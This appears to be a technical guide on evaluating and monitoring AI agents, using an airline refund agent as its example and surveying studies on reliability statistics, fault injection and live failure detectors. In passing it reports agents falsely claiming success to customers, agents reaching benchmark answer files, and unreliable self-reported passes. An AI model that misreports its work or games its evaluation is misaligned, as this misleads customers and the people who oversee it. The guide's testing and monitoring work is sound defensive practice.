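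With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a different task, therefore poorly predicts how a new team will behave.

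A model read the transcripts to check whether any agent had tested the complete software, noticed that it missed sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap in the news task, and the 16% could be due to chance. Srinivasan and colleagues also caution that they observed these behaviours without controlling them, so even the 84% doesn't show that they caused the gap.

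They then tried several remedies. The table shows each remedy's average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat for the team | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

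The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. In the document, the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy, although it didn't fully close the gap in the news task. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either.

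The evidence covers only Claude models, and a higher safety score always came with worse performance on the other goal. But the remedy is easy to try. If the airline splits its agent, it can make one of the three responsible for checking the booking and payment records against the customer's request before the run ends, and let that agent hold a refund. It should also run its scenarios with a single agent, since the simplest remedy may be not to split the work.

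### Where to inject first

Each injection point exposes something that the others can't.

| Injection point | What to try first | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A false success; a timeout after a refund has gone through | Whether the agent checks the records before it believes a tool |
| Model connection | A truncated reply; an empty reply; an outage between a cancellation and its refund | Whether the harness catches a damaged reply, and what the customer receives when the model is unavailable |
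| Messages between agents | A handoff with one amount missing; a lost handoff; a duplicated refund request | Whether the receiving agent checks its instructions and can get the facts elsewhere |
| None: a team and a single agent on the same scenarios | No fault | Whether anyone checks the whole task |

The airline has one agent, so testing messages between agents can wait until it adds another. If it has a week, it should spend most of it on tool calls, where a fault can directly leave a booking or payment wrong. A day on the model connection would cover the three faults in the table. Once the airline has more than one agent, it should run the comparison without faults first, because that needs no injector and its team runs can serve as controls for the later tests.

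The team should inject one fault at a time at first and keep the injector's log, because the cause of a failure is hard to work out from the record of the run. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications and asked models to identify each one from that record. The best model's first guess was right in 24.8% of cases. Its top three guesses included the right fault in 24 of the 25 cases where a tool had failed, but in only four of the 25 where a tool's result had been corrupted. For bypassed guardrails, where a safety check approved a request it should have blocked, they included the right fault in one case of 25.

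## Measuring reliability and deciding what the results support

One pass shows that an agent can complete a scenario. To decide on a release, the airline's team needs to know how often the agent would fail in real use, so the team has to repeat its scenarios, count the failures and work out which failure rates the counts can rule out.

### Repeating a scenario

The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of them does. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

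pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%, while its pass@8 is almost exactly 100%. If eight customers make the same request, there is a 57% chance that the agent fails at least one of them, so pass^k is more useful to an airline than pass@k.

To estimate pass^k from m recorded runs, the team calculates the probability that k of them, picked at random, are all successes. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 3, that is 84 of the 120 possible picks, or 70%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes researchers for often reporting only a single-run success rate and seldom saying how many runs they used. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper's finding that scores on a coding benchmark varied by up to six percentage points depending on which run the testers picked.

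### Why repeats are not a sample of all tasks

The formula p^k is inaccurate when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. One has a 90% chance on every task, so it succeeds eight times in a row 43% of the time. The other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The airline would much prefer the second agent, because staff can find the task it fails and handle it themselves.

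Across a set of tasks, pass^k is the average of p^k, where p is each task's success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that this average is never lower than the overall success rate raised to the power k. A large gap between the two means the runs share something that affects the result, such as task difficulty, a prompt template or cached data.

The share of tasks an agent passes every time can be much higher than its single-run pass rate suggests. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. It passed 19.3% of single runs. If it had the same chance of passing every task, it would be expected to pass about 0.03% of tasks all five times, but it did so on 12 tasks (13.8%). It passed another 12 only some of the time.

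This matters for sample size. Sediqin and colleagues split the variance of the scores into 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. With T tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

0.143/T + 0.040/(T × K)

With 87 tasks run five times each, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is about 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. Treating the 435 runs as independent would give 0.021, half the correct figure. The 435 runs give about as much precision as single runs on 105 different tasks, and repeating the same 87 tasks indefinitely would only reduce the error to 0.041.

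NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The right error also depends on which of these is being estimated. If the airline cared only about those 87 tasks, the error would be about 0.01. But its customers will make requests that aren't among them, so it should usually use spare effort to test new scenarios, and run many repeats only of scenarios where an occasional failure would do serious harm.

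Five repeats also give only a rough estimate of how consistent an agent is. In the first set of runs, 25.3% of Sonnet's tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 of the same tasks, 46% changed. Newer models can be inconsistent too. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 21 of the 43 tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 passed in its first run had a different result in at least one of five runs.

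### Failures too rare to see in testing

Suppose the team runs n tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the team can't yet rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

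p ≈ 3/n

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three estimates an upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of runs. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, yet at that rate an airline's agent with 10,000 runs a day would fail about once a day.

The test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 20,000 runs, half the rate the team wants to exclude, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If the team allows one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the team would need around 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

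Fault injection lets the team test some of these claims with far fewer runs. Say the payment service pays a refund and then times out in one run in 1,000. The team would need 300,000 ordinary runs to see 300 such timeouts, but it can inject the timeout in every one of 300 tests. If the agent issues no second refund in those tests, the true rate is probably below 1% of timeouts. Timeouts affect one run in 1,000, so double refunds from this cause should occur in fewer than one run in 100,000, or less than about once every ten days. The estimate covers no other cause of double refunds, and it depends on the accuracy of the airline's figure for how often the timeout happens.

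The 300 tests should use different amounts, bookings and wording, because repeating one booking 300 times shows little about how the agent handles others. A run counts as clean only if it passes the end-state check.

Some reliability targets are too strict to verify by testing. Rabanser and colleagues mention the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion flight hours without such an error to demonstrate. For the worst failures, evidence of reliability has to come from the system's design. A credential that can't cancel more than one booking per run is better protection against mass cancellation than any number of runs in which the agent didn't attempt it.

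### Weighting the results by traffic

A good test set has far more edge cases than real traffic does, so its raw failure rate is too high. The team can correct this by sorting requests into groups, measuring each group's failure rate and weighting it by the group's share of traffic. If group h makes up a share W_h of traffic and fails at rate p_h in n_h independent test runs, the estimate and its variance are

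failure rate = Σ W_h × p_h

variance = Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

An improved version of the airline's agent might fail on 30% of edge cases, which are 1% of traffic, and on 0.5% of everything else. Its overall failure rate would be 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.795%, or about 80 failures a day, 30 of them from edge cases. Edge cases would therefore cause 38% of failures. If they made up half of a test set, the raw failure rate would be about 15%, roughly 19 times the rate in real traffic.

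The table shows how precisely 2,000 test runs would measure these rates, depending on how the team divides the runs. The errors are standard errors in percentage points.

| Edge-case runs | Ordinary runs | Error in the overall rate | Error in the edge-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, as in traffic | 1,980 | 0.19 | 10.2 |
| 123, the best split for the overall rate | 1,877 | 0.17 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.22 | 1.4 |

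Copying the traffic mix is a poor choice because we can learn almost nothing about edge cases from 20 runs. An even split makes the overall estimate slightly worse but the edge-case estimate seven times better, which seems worthwhile when edge cases cause so many of the problems.

The weights are uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues note that classical reliability engineering depends on an operational profile, a description of the demands a system will meet, and that a general-purpose agent has no fixed one. An airline can estimate its mix of requests from its logs, but that mix can change overnight. If a storm raised edge cases from 1% to 10% of traffic, the same agent would fail about 345 times a day instead of 80.

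### Princeton's measures of reliability

An overall failure rate doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably from one that fails at random. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes, found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

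| Dimension | Question | Main formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcome: the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate. Actions: 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs, calculated once for the mix of actions and once for their order. Resources: e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls. |
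| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1, for tool faults, altered data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Brier score: 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Two other measures cover calibration and AUROC. |
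| Safety | How bad are its failures? | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times their average severity |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, with safety left out as a separate constraint.

Predictability needs two further measures, calibration and AUROC. Calibration compares an agent's stated confidence with its actual success rate. An agent that is 70% confident about every run and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the airline choose which runs a person should check. AUROC measures whether the agent's confidence is higher on the runs that succeed than on those that fail.

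The corrected formula for outcome consistency gives 1 to a task that always passes or always fails, 0.36 to one that passes four times in five, and 0 to one that passes half the time. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version overestimated the variation and so gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Under that version, a task that passed four times in five scored the same as one that passed three times in five, and the old consistency figures aren't comparable with the new ones.

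Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were the 165 questions in the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks in the tau-bench benchmark that Cuadron and colleagues had found to be free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, then again with injected faults, changed data formats and reworded requests. Each agent also rated its own confidence after finishing, and a language model checked for broken rules.

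The main finding is that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of releases while reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Calibration improved, but on GAIA the agents became no better at telling their successes from their failures.

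Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how reliability is scored. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Eight of the 15 agents can't improve on their fault scores, which are already perfect. An agent can also be perfectly consistent by always failing. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent with 71.1% accuracy. The slow progress on consistency is better evidence of a gap, because those scores still have plenty of room to rise.

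Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. They accept it for an agent that never fails, but no current agent is close to that. They also concede that consistency isn't always desirable, such as in a brainstorming tool. But an airline's refund decisions should be consistent, because customers in the same position should be treated the same way.

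The most relevant result for the airline may be that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Severe violations were rare, but the study is too small to show how rare. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs. Even if all of them were independent and free of failures, they would rule out only failure rates above 2.3%, or 230 failed runs a day at the airline.

Other details probably make the agents look better than they would in use. The researchers set the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero wherever they could. They also had to block agents from reaching some of GAIA's answers, which were in a file next to the task or on websites that copied the benchmark. The airline should make sure its own agent can't read the expected end state.

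### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An agent that is inconsistent on easy tasks is more worrying than one that fails a hard task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they got at least one right answer within four tries in every family of question variants. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

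Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions partly because at least one of five recent models had got each one wrong at least once in four attempts, so the results overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a text-based support agent rarely needs visual perception.

The two studies agree that a high single-run score can hide a lot of inconsistency, and the exam extends this finding to models released after Princeton's tests. However, their measures differ, because always getting a question wrong lowers a model's consistency score on the exam but not its outcome consistency in Princeton's tests. The exam uses single questions without tools, so it tests the model separately from the harness but can't show how an agent would behave over 20 steps. Because it compares models at one point in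 time, it is also no evidence that reliability is improving slowly.

### What a fault test can prove

Repeating and weighting tests gives the team a failure rate. When the failures come from injected faults, the team also has to work out what, if anything, the agent did wrong. If a tool falsely reports success and the agent repeats this to a customer, the agent may have ignored evidence of the error or had no such evidence.

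He, Dong and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *SSCBench*. They ran five models on tau-bench's retail and airline tasks with four types of fault, for 1,191 runs in total. One fault was a false success like the airline's, which the agent could discover by reading the unchanged reservation. They recorded when that evidence entered the agent's context and when the agent first relied on the supposed change, for example by telling the customer about it.

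In the main analysis of this fault, the agent adopted the false fact in 101 of 141 runs. The table divides these runs by when the agent saw the unchanged reservation.

| The agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that adopted the false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the fact | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Of the 44 runs that adopted the false fact and saw contrary evidence at some point, only 17 saw it in time. The test is therefore good evidence that a false success usually spreads into what the agent says and does. There is less support for the harsher claim that agents disregard evidence they already have, which rests on 17 of 57 runs. He and colleagues also warn that the comparison is descriptive, because the agents decided whether to look.

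GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never did in 30. The results also depended on whether the interface included a cue to read the reservation back. In a paired test of 115 runs, agents had the evidence in time in 54 runs with the cue and in none when the researchers removed it. They adopted the false fact in 76 runs with the cue and in every run without it.

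Another fault produced clearer evidence of neglect. The tool's reply gave both flight dates, with the return before the outward flight, and all 149 runs used the impossible return date.

The airline can use this distinction to decide what to fix. If its agent never looks at the booking, the harness can read it back automatically. If the agent reads the old flight time and confirms the new one anyway, more information won't help, and the harness has to compare the records itself and block the message.

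He and colleagues also recommend reporting separately whether an agent avoided an error, later took it back, and repaired the damage. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer maintained the false claim at the end, but only the final booking record can show whether the flight was changed.

Labelling these events automatically is difficult. In about half of the runs where the agent adopted the false fact, the best automated method that covered every fault identified the agent's first reliance on it. The airline should have people read a sample of trajectories before it trusts such labels.

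### A release rule for the airline

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that aircraft systems must meet a separate reliability target for each category of consequence before they enter service. The airline can likewise set separate targets for its agent, which must pass every row of the table below. The limits are invented, and an airline would set its own based on the consequences of each failure.

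| Failures | Requirement for release | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mass cancellation | The booking system refuses to cancel more than one booking per run, even when an engineer calls the tool directly. | The limit works, whatever the agent tries |
| False success from the booking tool, cancellation without clear consent, second refund after a timeout | For each one, 300 varied runs that create the situation, with no failures | The agent fails in fewer than 1% of such situations |
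| Telling a customer about a change that the agent never attempted | 3,000 runs with the same mix of requests as real traffic, with no failures | Fewer than 1 run in 1,000, or 10 a day |
| Everything else | A weighted failure rate below 1% at the top of its 95% confidence range, and no group of requests above 5% | Ordinary mistakes are tolerably rare, including on edge cases |

The airline lists the second refund as medium severity, but it belongs with the severe failures because the money is so hard to recover.

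The present agent would fail. It falsely claims to have completed a task about 90 times a day, so the team should expect around 27 false claims in 3,000 runs. Improvements elsewhere would not compensate, so the team would have to add a check of the records before the agent sends its last message.

The limit on each group's failure rate matters too. The improved agent in the earlier example has an overall failure rate of 0.795%, which looks acceptable, but it fails on 30% of edge cases. The airline can still release the agent for other requests and send the edge cases, which are 1% of requests, to staff. That would mean 100 handovers and about 30 fewer failures a day.

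Sediqin and colleagues used a strict rule to decide which benchmark passes to trust. A pass had to meet four conditions: the grader confirmed it, the agent had worked out the answer, the agent's claims were honest, and the result stayed stable over five runs. On Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 passes met all four. On Terminal-Bench, which they tested with newer models, 76 of 180 did.

A good agent may also fail the test through bad luck. If it makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 risky situations, it has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without one, and only a 41% chance of doing so for all three failures in the second row. If the team simply reruns the test after a failure, a worse agent may eventually pass by chance. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 runs, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. After any failure, the team should find the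 cause, fix it, and start again with new scenarios.

Even if the agent passes, it could still fail every day at the airline's scale, so the airline should release it gradually. With 1% of traffic, the agent would handle 100 runs a day and could do little damage, but it would take 300 days to accumulate 30,000 runs. With 10%, it would take a month. Those runs count as evidence only if someone compares the booking and payment records with what customers asked for. The airline should return the agent to testing after any severe failure.

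## Choosing a detector for runs in progress

Checking the records after a run shows whether it failed, but by then the money may be gone. A detector has to work during the run. After each step, it scores what has happened so far, and if the run is failing, the score has to rise early enough for someone to act.

### Warning during a run and explaining it afterwards

Much of the research on agent failures is about finding the faulty step once a run is over. Such a method is given the whole trajectory of a run known to have failed, and it answers once. A live detector has only the steps so far and must answer after each one, usually about a run that is going well. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentForesight* that an after-the-fact method can't simply be applied to live runs, because it assumes that the run failed. It would look for a faulty step even in a healthy run.

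Whether a warning is early enough depends on the action it needs to prevent. If the airline's agent sends a refund at step 12, a warning at step 15 is too late to stop the payment but still leaves time to correct the message to the customer.

Detectors also differ in what they estimate. Some estimate whether a run is unusual, others whether it will fail or whether the agent has already made a mistake. A few check only whether the next action is dangerous. These results can differ for the same run. For example, a run involving a ticket that spans two airlines is unusual but may succeed. If an agent believes a false report of success, it has made a mistake, but the run looks ordinary.

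### What a detector can read

| Signal | What it can reveal | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | An empty reply, or a refund for the wrong amount | A false "success" looks like a real one |
| Errors | An outage or a rejected request | Silent faults produce none |
| Repeated actions | A loop, or a second refund | A sensible retry looks the same |
| Latency | A struggling service, or a run stuck waiting | Most wrong decisions take a normal amount of time |
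| Cost | A run that wanders or calls too many tools | Short, confident mistakes are cheap |
| Text | An invented fare rule, or a reply that ignores the request | Confident wording resembles success |
| Internal activations | Unusual processing that the words don't show | The team needs the model's weights, or a stand-in |

Tool names and error statuses are easy to collect but leave out much of what happens in a step, including its arguments, results and text. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small network that received only those two signals with one that received the full record of each step. The second network scored an average of 13 to 22 points higher out of 100, depending on the benchmark, at ranking risky steps above safe ones. The networks also differed in design and training time, so the extra signals may not explain the whole gap.

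Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while it produces text. An airline that rents its model through an API can't read them. It could instead run an open-weight model over the transcript and read that model's activations, as Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did for GPT-4o runs in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*.

### Learning what normal runs look like

Successful runs are much easier to collect than labelled failures, so some detectors are trained only on successes and flag whatever departs from the pattern. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes one that takes a task and a list of actions. One small network turns the task into a vector of 128 numbers. Another compresses the actions into a second vector, then rebuilds the list from it. A large distance between the two vectors suggests the wrong plan for the task, and a poor reconstruction suggests a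 badly formed plan.

Advani trained the detector on 5,752 good plans. For the main tests, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into other good plans, such as closing a music app halfway through a search for songs. The detector's F1, which balances the share of flags that are right against the share of bad plans it catches, was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. Scoring a plan took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, at least 17 times faster than asking a language model. Accuracy fell as plans got longer, from an F1 of 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of more than ten steps. The airline's runs have about 20 steps.

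Trajectory Guard scores finished plans, which list the agent's actions but not the tools' replies. When the airline's booking tool falsely reports success, the agent's list of actions can be identical to that of a healthy run, so this detector would miss the failure.

Yeh and colleagues' detector, OAT, works on activations. It reduces each step to 64 numbers and learns how those numbers change over a successful run. A step's score is the distance between its actual numbers and the predicted ones. Training required only about 100 successful runs and no labels. On 88 failed runs from the same tool-use benchmark, OAT reached an F1 of 0.44 at identifying the steps that caused the failure, against 0.18 for GPT-5. But Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector that looks at each step alone, reached 0.41. Most of the advantage over GPT-5 therefore seems to come from having examples of normal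 steps, and very little from modelling how a run unfolds.

OAT isn't a live detector either, at least as Yeh and colleagues tested it. They tested it only on runs that had already failed. The method also places each step on a scale from 0 to 1 using the run's final length and draws a smooth curve through all the steps, so later steps affect the scores of earlier ones. Their threshold would also be a problem because, by design, about 20% of steps in successful runs exceed it, which would mean four flagged steps in a typical successful run at the airline.

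### Learning from how runs ended

PrefixGuard needs both failed and successful runs, but the only label it needs for each is the final verdict. It turns every step into a record with fixed fields, counts the words in the record, and assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the events so far, then estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon.

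The training labels are based on the verdict. If a run fails at step 20 and the horizon is three, steps 17 to 20 count as risky and steps 1 to 16 as safe, even if the agent made its mistake at step 5. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run counts as risky. Each cell below gives the result for a horizon of three steps, then for an unlimited one.

| Benchmark | Failed runs caught before the last step | Average share of the run still to come | Healthy runs with a false alarm |
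|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 51% / 66% | 4% / 40% | 7% / 9% |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 99.7% / 88% | 17% / 55% | 12% / 11% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 74% / 70% | 6% / 56% | 9% / 10% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% / 88% | 22% / 62% | 10% / 11% |

On customer-service tasks, a longer horizon made the average warning come about 11 steps before the end of a 20-step run instead of about three, but the monitor missed more failures. These figures count steps to the end of the conversation rather than to the refund, so the airline would have to measure its own warning times, counting back from the first step that changes a record.

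The results probably overstate the monitor's performance. All 392 customer-service tasks appear in both the training and test data, with about 19 training runs for each, so the monitor may partly have learned which tasks are hard. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on new tasks or new agents. This matters less for the airline, because many of its requests repeat, but a new fare policy or a new model could suddenly make the monitor out of date.

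It also learns to overlook any failures that the verdicts leave out. Huang and colleagues checked 265 retail runs that had passed the benchmark and found that 21 violated at least one of five tool-use rules, such as returning money only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. The airline has to base its verdicts on the booking and payment records. If it uses the agent's closing messages instead, runs in which the agent falsely reported success will be used to train the detector as examples of good runs.

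PrefixGuard can also condense its event histories into a map of states, averaging between 5 and 32 states, that keeps about 91% of the network's ranking performance. An engineer can replay a run on the map to find where it went wrong. In one phone-support case, the first alert came at step 13 of 20, and the agent then kept repeating repairs without changing the network mode from 2G.

### Training a language model to audit steps

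A language model can read a trajectory and judge it, though a model not trained for the task isn't very good at it. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge whether a run is anomalous and identify the first bad step. For training data, they inserted errors at chosen steps in successful runs and had a stronger model continue from there. This gave them more than 63,000 runs, half of them anomalous, and labeling them took almost no work.

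Training raised the F1 from 70% to 82%. The trained model, TrajAD, identified the right step with a roughly matching explanation in 54% of cases, while no untrained model reached 10%. In one household task, the agent kept toggling the tap after the plate was clean. TrajAD flagged the first unnecessary toggle, but an untrained model classified the run as normal because the plate ended up in the cabinet.

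When Liu and colleagues left household tasks out of the training data, detection on those tasks barely declined, but the share of errors located fell from 53% to 38%. The drop matters because they propose to check a run at fixed intervals and roll it back to just before the error, which requires locating the error. They report no results for the rollback, and their scores come from complete runs.

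AgentForesight is closer to what the airline needs, since Zhang and colleagues tested it after every step. Their 7-billion-parameter model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies the step and the agent responsible. They first trained it on pairs of the opening steps of runs that differ by one step, the decisive mistake, and then rewarded it for identifying the right step. The roughly 2,300 runs covered maths, coding and research tasks. The researchers inserted the mistake in some failed runs, and several language models voted on where it was in others.

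The model found the exact step in 59.5% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of healthy ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, found the step almost as often (54.0%) but raised false alarms on 43.2% of healthy runs. The main benefit of the training was therefore fewer false alarms. Results were much weaker on research tasks than on maths and coding, which is a bad sign for the airline because research tasks involve more tool use.

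Zhang and colleagues also report that AgentForesight clearly beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by agent teams, with 57.7% of steps correct against 37.2%. This lead may come from how the scores were calculated. The percentages fit 15 correct out of 26 runs for AgentForesight and 16 out of 43 for DeepSeek, which suggests that each score leaves out the runs in which the model raised no alarm. If so, the two models located about the same number of mistakes.

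### Predicting a forbidden state

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk that a run will reach an unsafe state. An expert describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks which states are unsafe. The software counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. These form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The software uses the chain to calculate the chance that the run will never reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

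A chain for the airline's refunds, with invented probabilities, needs only four states. In "ready", no refund has gone through. In "unclear", the agent has sent a refund but received no reply. In "settled", the payment record shows exactly one refund. "Paid twice" is the forbidden state. Runs end in one of the last two states.

| From | To ready | To unclear | To settled | To paid twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
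| Ready | – | 0.5% | 99.5% | – |
| Unclear | 10% | – | 70% | 20% |

Let r be the chance of eventually paying twice from "ready" and u the chance from "unclear". Then

r = 0.005 × u

u = 0.20 + 0.10 × r

Substituting the first equation into the second gives u = 0.20 / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.200, and r is about 0.001. The run's chance of staying safe is 99.9% while the refund is ready and 80% once a reply fails to arrive. With the threshold at 90%, the harness pauses the run as soon as the outcome becomes unclear, before the agent can send the refund again. If the airline makes 2,000 refunds a day, the harness pauses ten runs a day, and two of those pauses prevent a double payment. A threshold of 70% would never pause a run, and one of 99.95% would pause every refund.

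The 20% matters most, and ordinary runs provide little data on it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, but 30 refunds would most likely include no unclear outcomes. Their method for household tasks adds one to the count of every possible move, so with no data it would give each of the three moves out of "unclear" a probability of one third. Fault injection is a better source, because 300 injected timeouts would let the team estimate the 20% to within about 4.5 percentage points.

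Some impressive published results depend on the threshold. In a driving simulator, with driving software that wasn't a language model, ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios. With the threshold at 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but its warnings came from 15.8 seconds to only 0.01 seconds before a violation. At 50%, it raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives, and at 70% on all of them.

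The household tests did use one, GPT-4o mini, and their results suggest that the response to an alarm can matter as much as the detector. Without a monitor, 40.6% of tasks ended unsafely and the agent completed 59.4%. Stopping the run whenever the chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe outcomes to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks. When the monitor instead added a warning to the prompt and let the agent reconsider, 14.1% of tasks ended unsafely and the agent completed 47.7%.

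The chain takes under 50 milliseconds per decision with up to 32 states, if the software calculates the probabilities in advance. But it has no memory, so it treats a first unclear refund and a third one alike, even though an agent that has already retried twice may well retry again.

### Enforcing written rules before an action

If the airline already knows that a refund with an unclear outcome is dangerous, it can forbid the retry directly. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response, which can be to stop, ask a person, run a set action or make the model reconsider. The paper's example intercepts a money transfer and asks the user to confirm it unless the recipient is a family member.

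The airline's rule would trigger before any refund, and the harness would pause the run if the outcome of the same passenger's last refund was unknown. This gives the same result as the four-state chain without estimating probabilities. A chain is worth using when risk builds up over several steps and no single action is clearly wrong. AgentSpec can also apply a rule when the agent is about to finish, which would be a good time to read the booking back and catch a false success.

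In household tests, hand-written rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In coding tests, the rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless on inspection. The rules add only milliseconds of delay. However, the researchers tested the coding rules on the same risks they had used to write them, so the results show that the rules work on known dangers but provide little evidence about unforeseen ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from examples, they caught 87% of risky code in new cases. It wrote driving rules without such examples, and these prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

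ProbGuard still needs an expert to define what is unsafe, and its household states took about 200 lines of code. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore seem to exaggerate when they present it as a way to avoid writing rules by hand. Wang, Poskitt and Sun worked on both systems, so their comparison of the two isn't independent.

### How far to trust the figures

Three of these detectors were trained or tested on deliberately inserted errors. Such errors are convenient because their position is known, but they may be easier to notice than real ones. Advani told GPT-5 to write steps that were logically inconsistent with the rest of the plan, and acknowledges a risk of circularity. Real errors may lack that inconsistency, since an agent that misreads a fare rule usually goes on to act consistently with its misreading.

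Test sets with equal numbers of good and bad runs also make detectors look more practical than they are. Trajectory Guard's scores imply false alarms on about 5% of good plans. At the airline, where only 2% of runs fail, the same rates would produce about 480 false alarms and 180 correct ones a day.

Comparing the families is harder still. Trajectory Guard, OAT and AgentForesight all report results on Who&When, but one gives the share of runs flagged, another an AUROC for steps and the third the share of steps located. Who&When contains only failed runs, so a detector that flagged every run would catch 100% of them.

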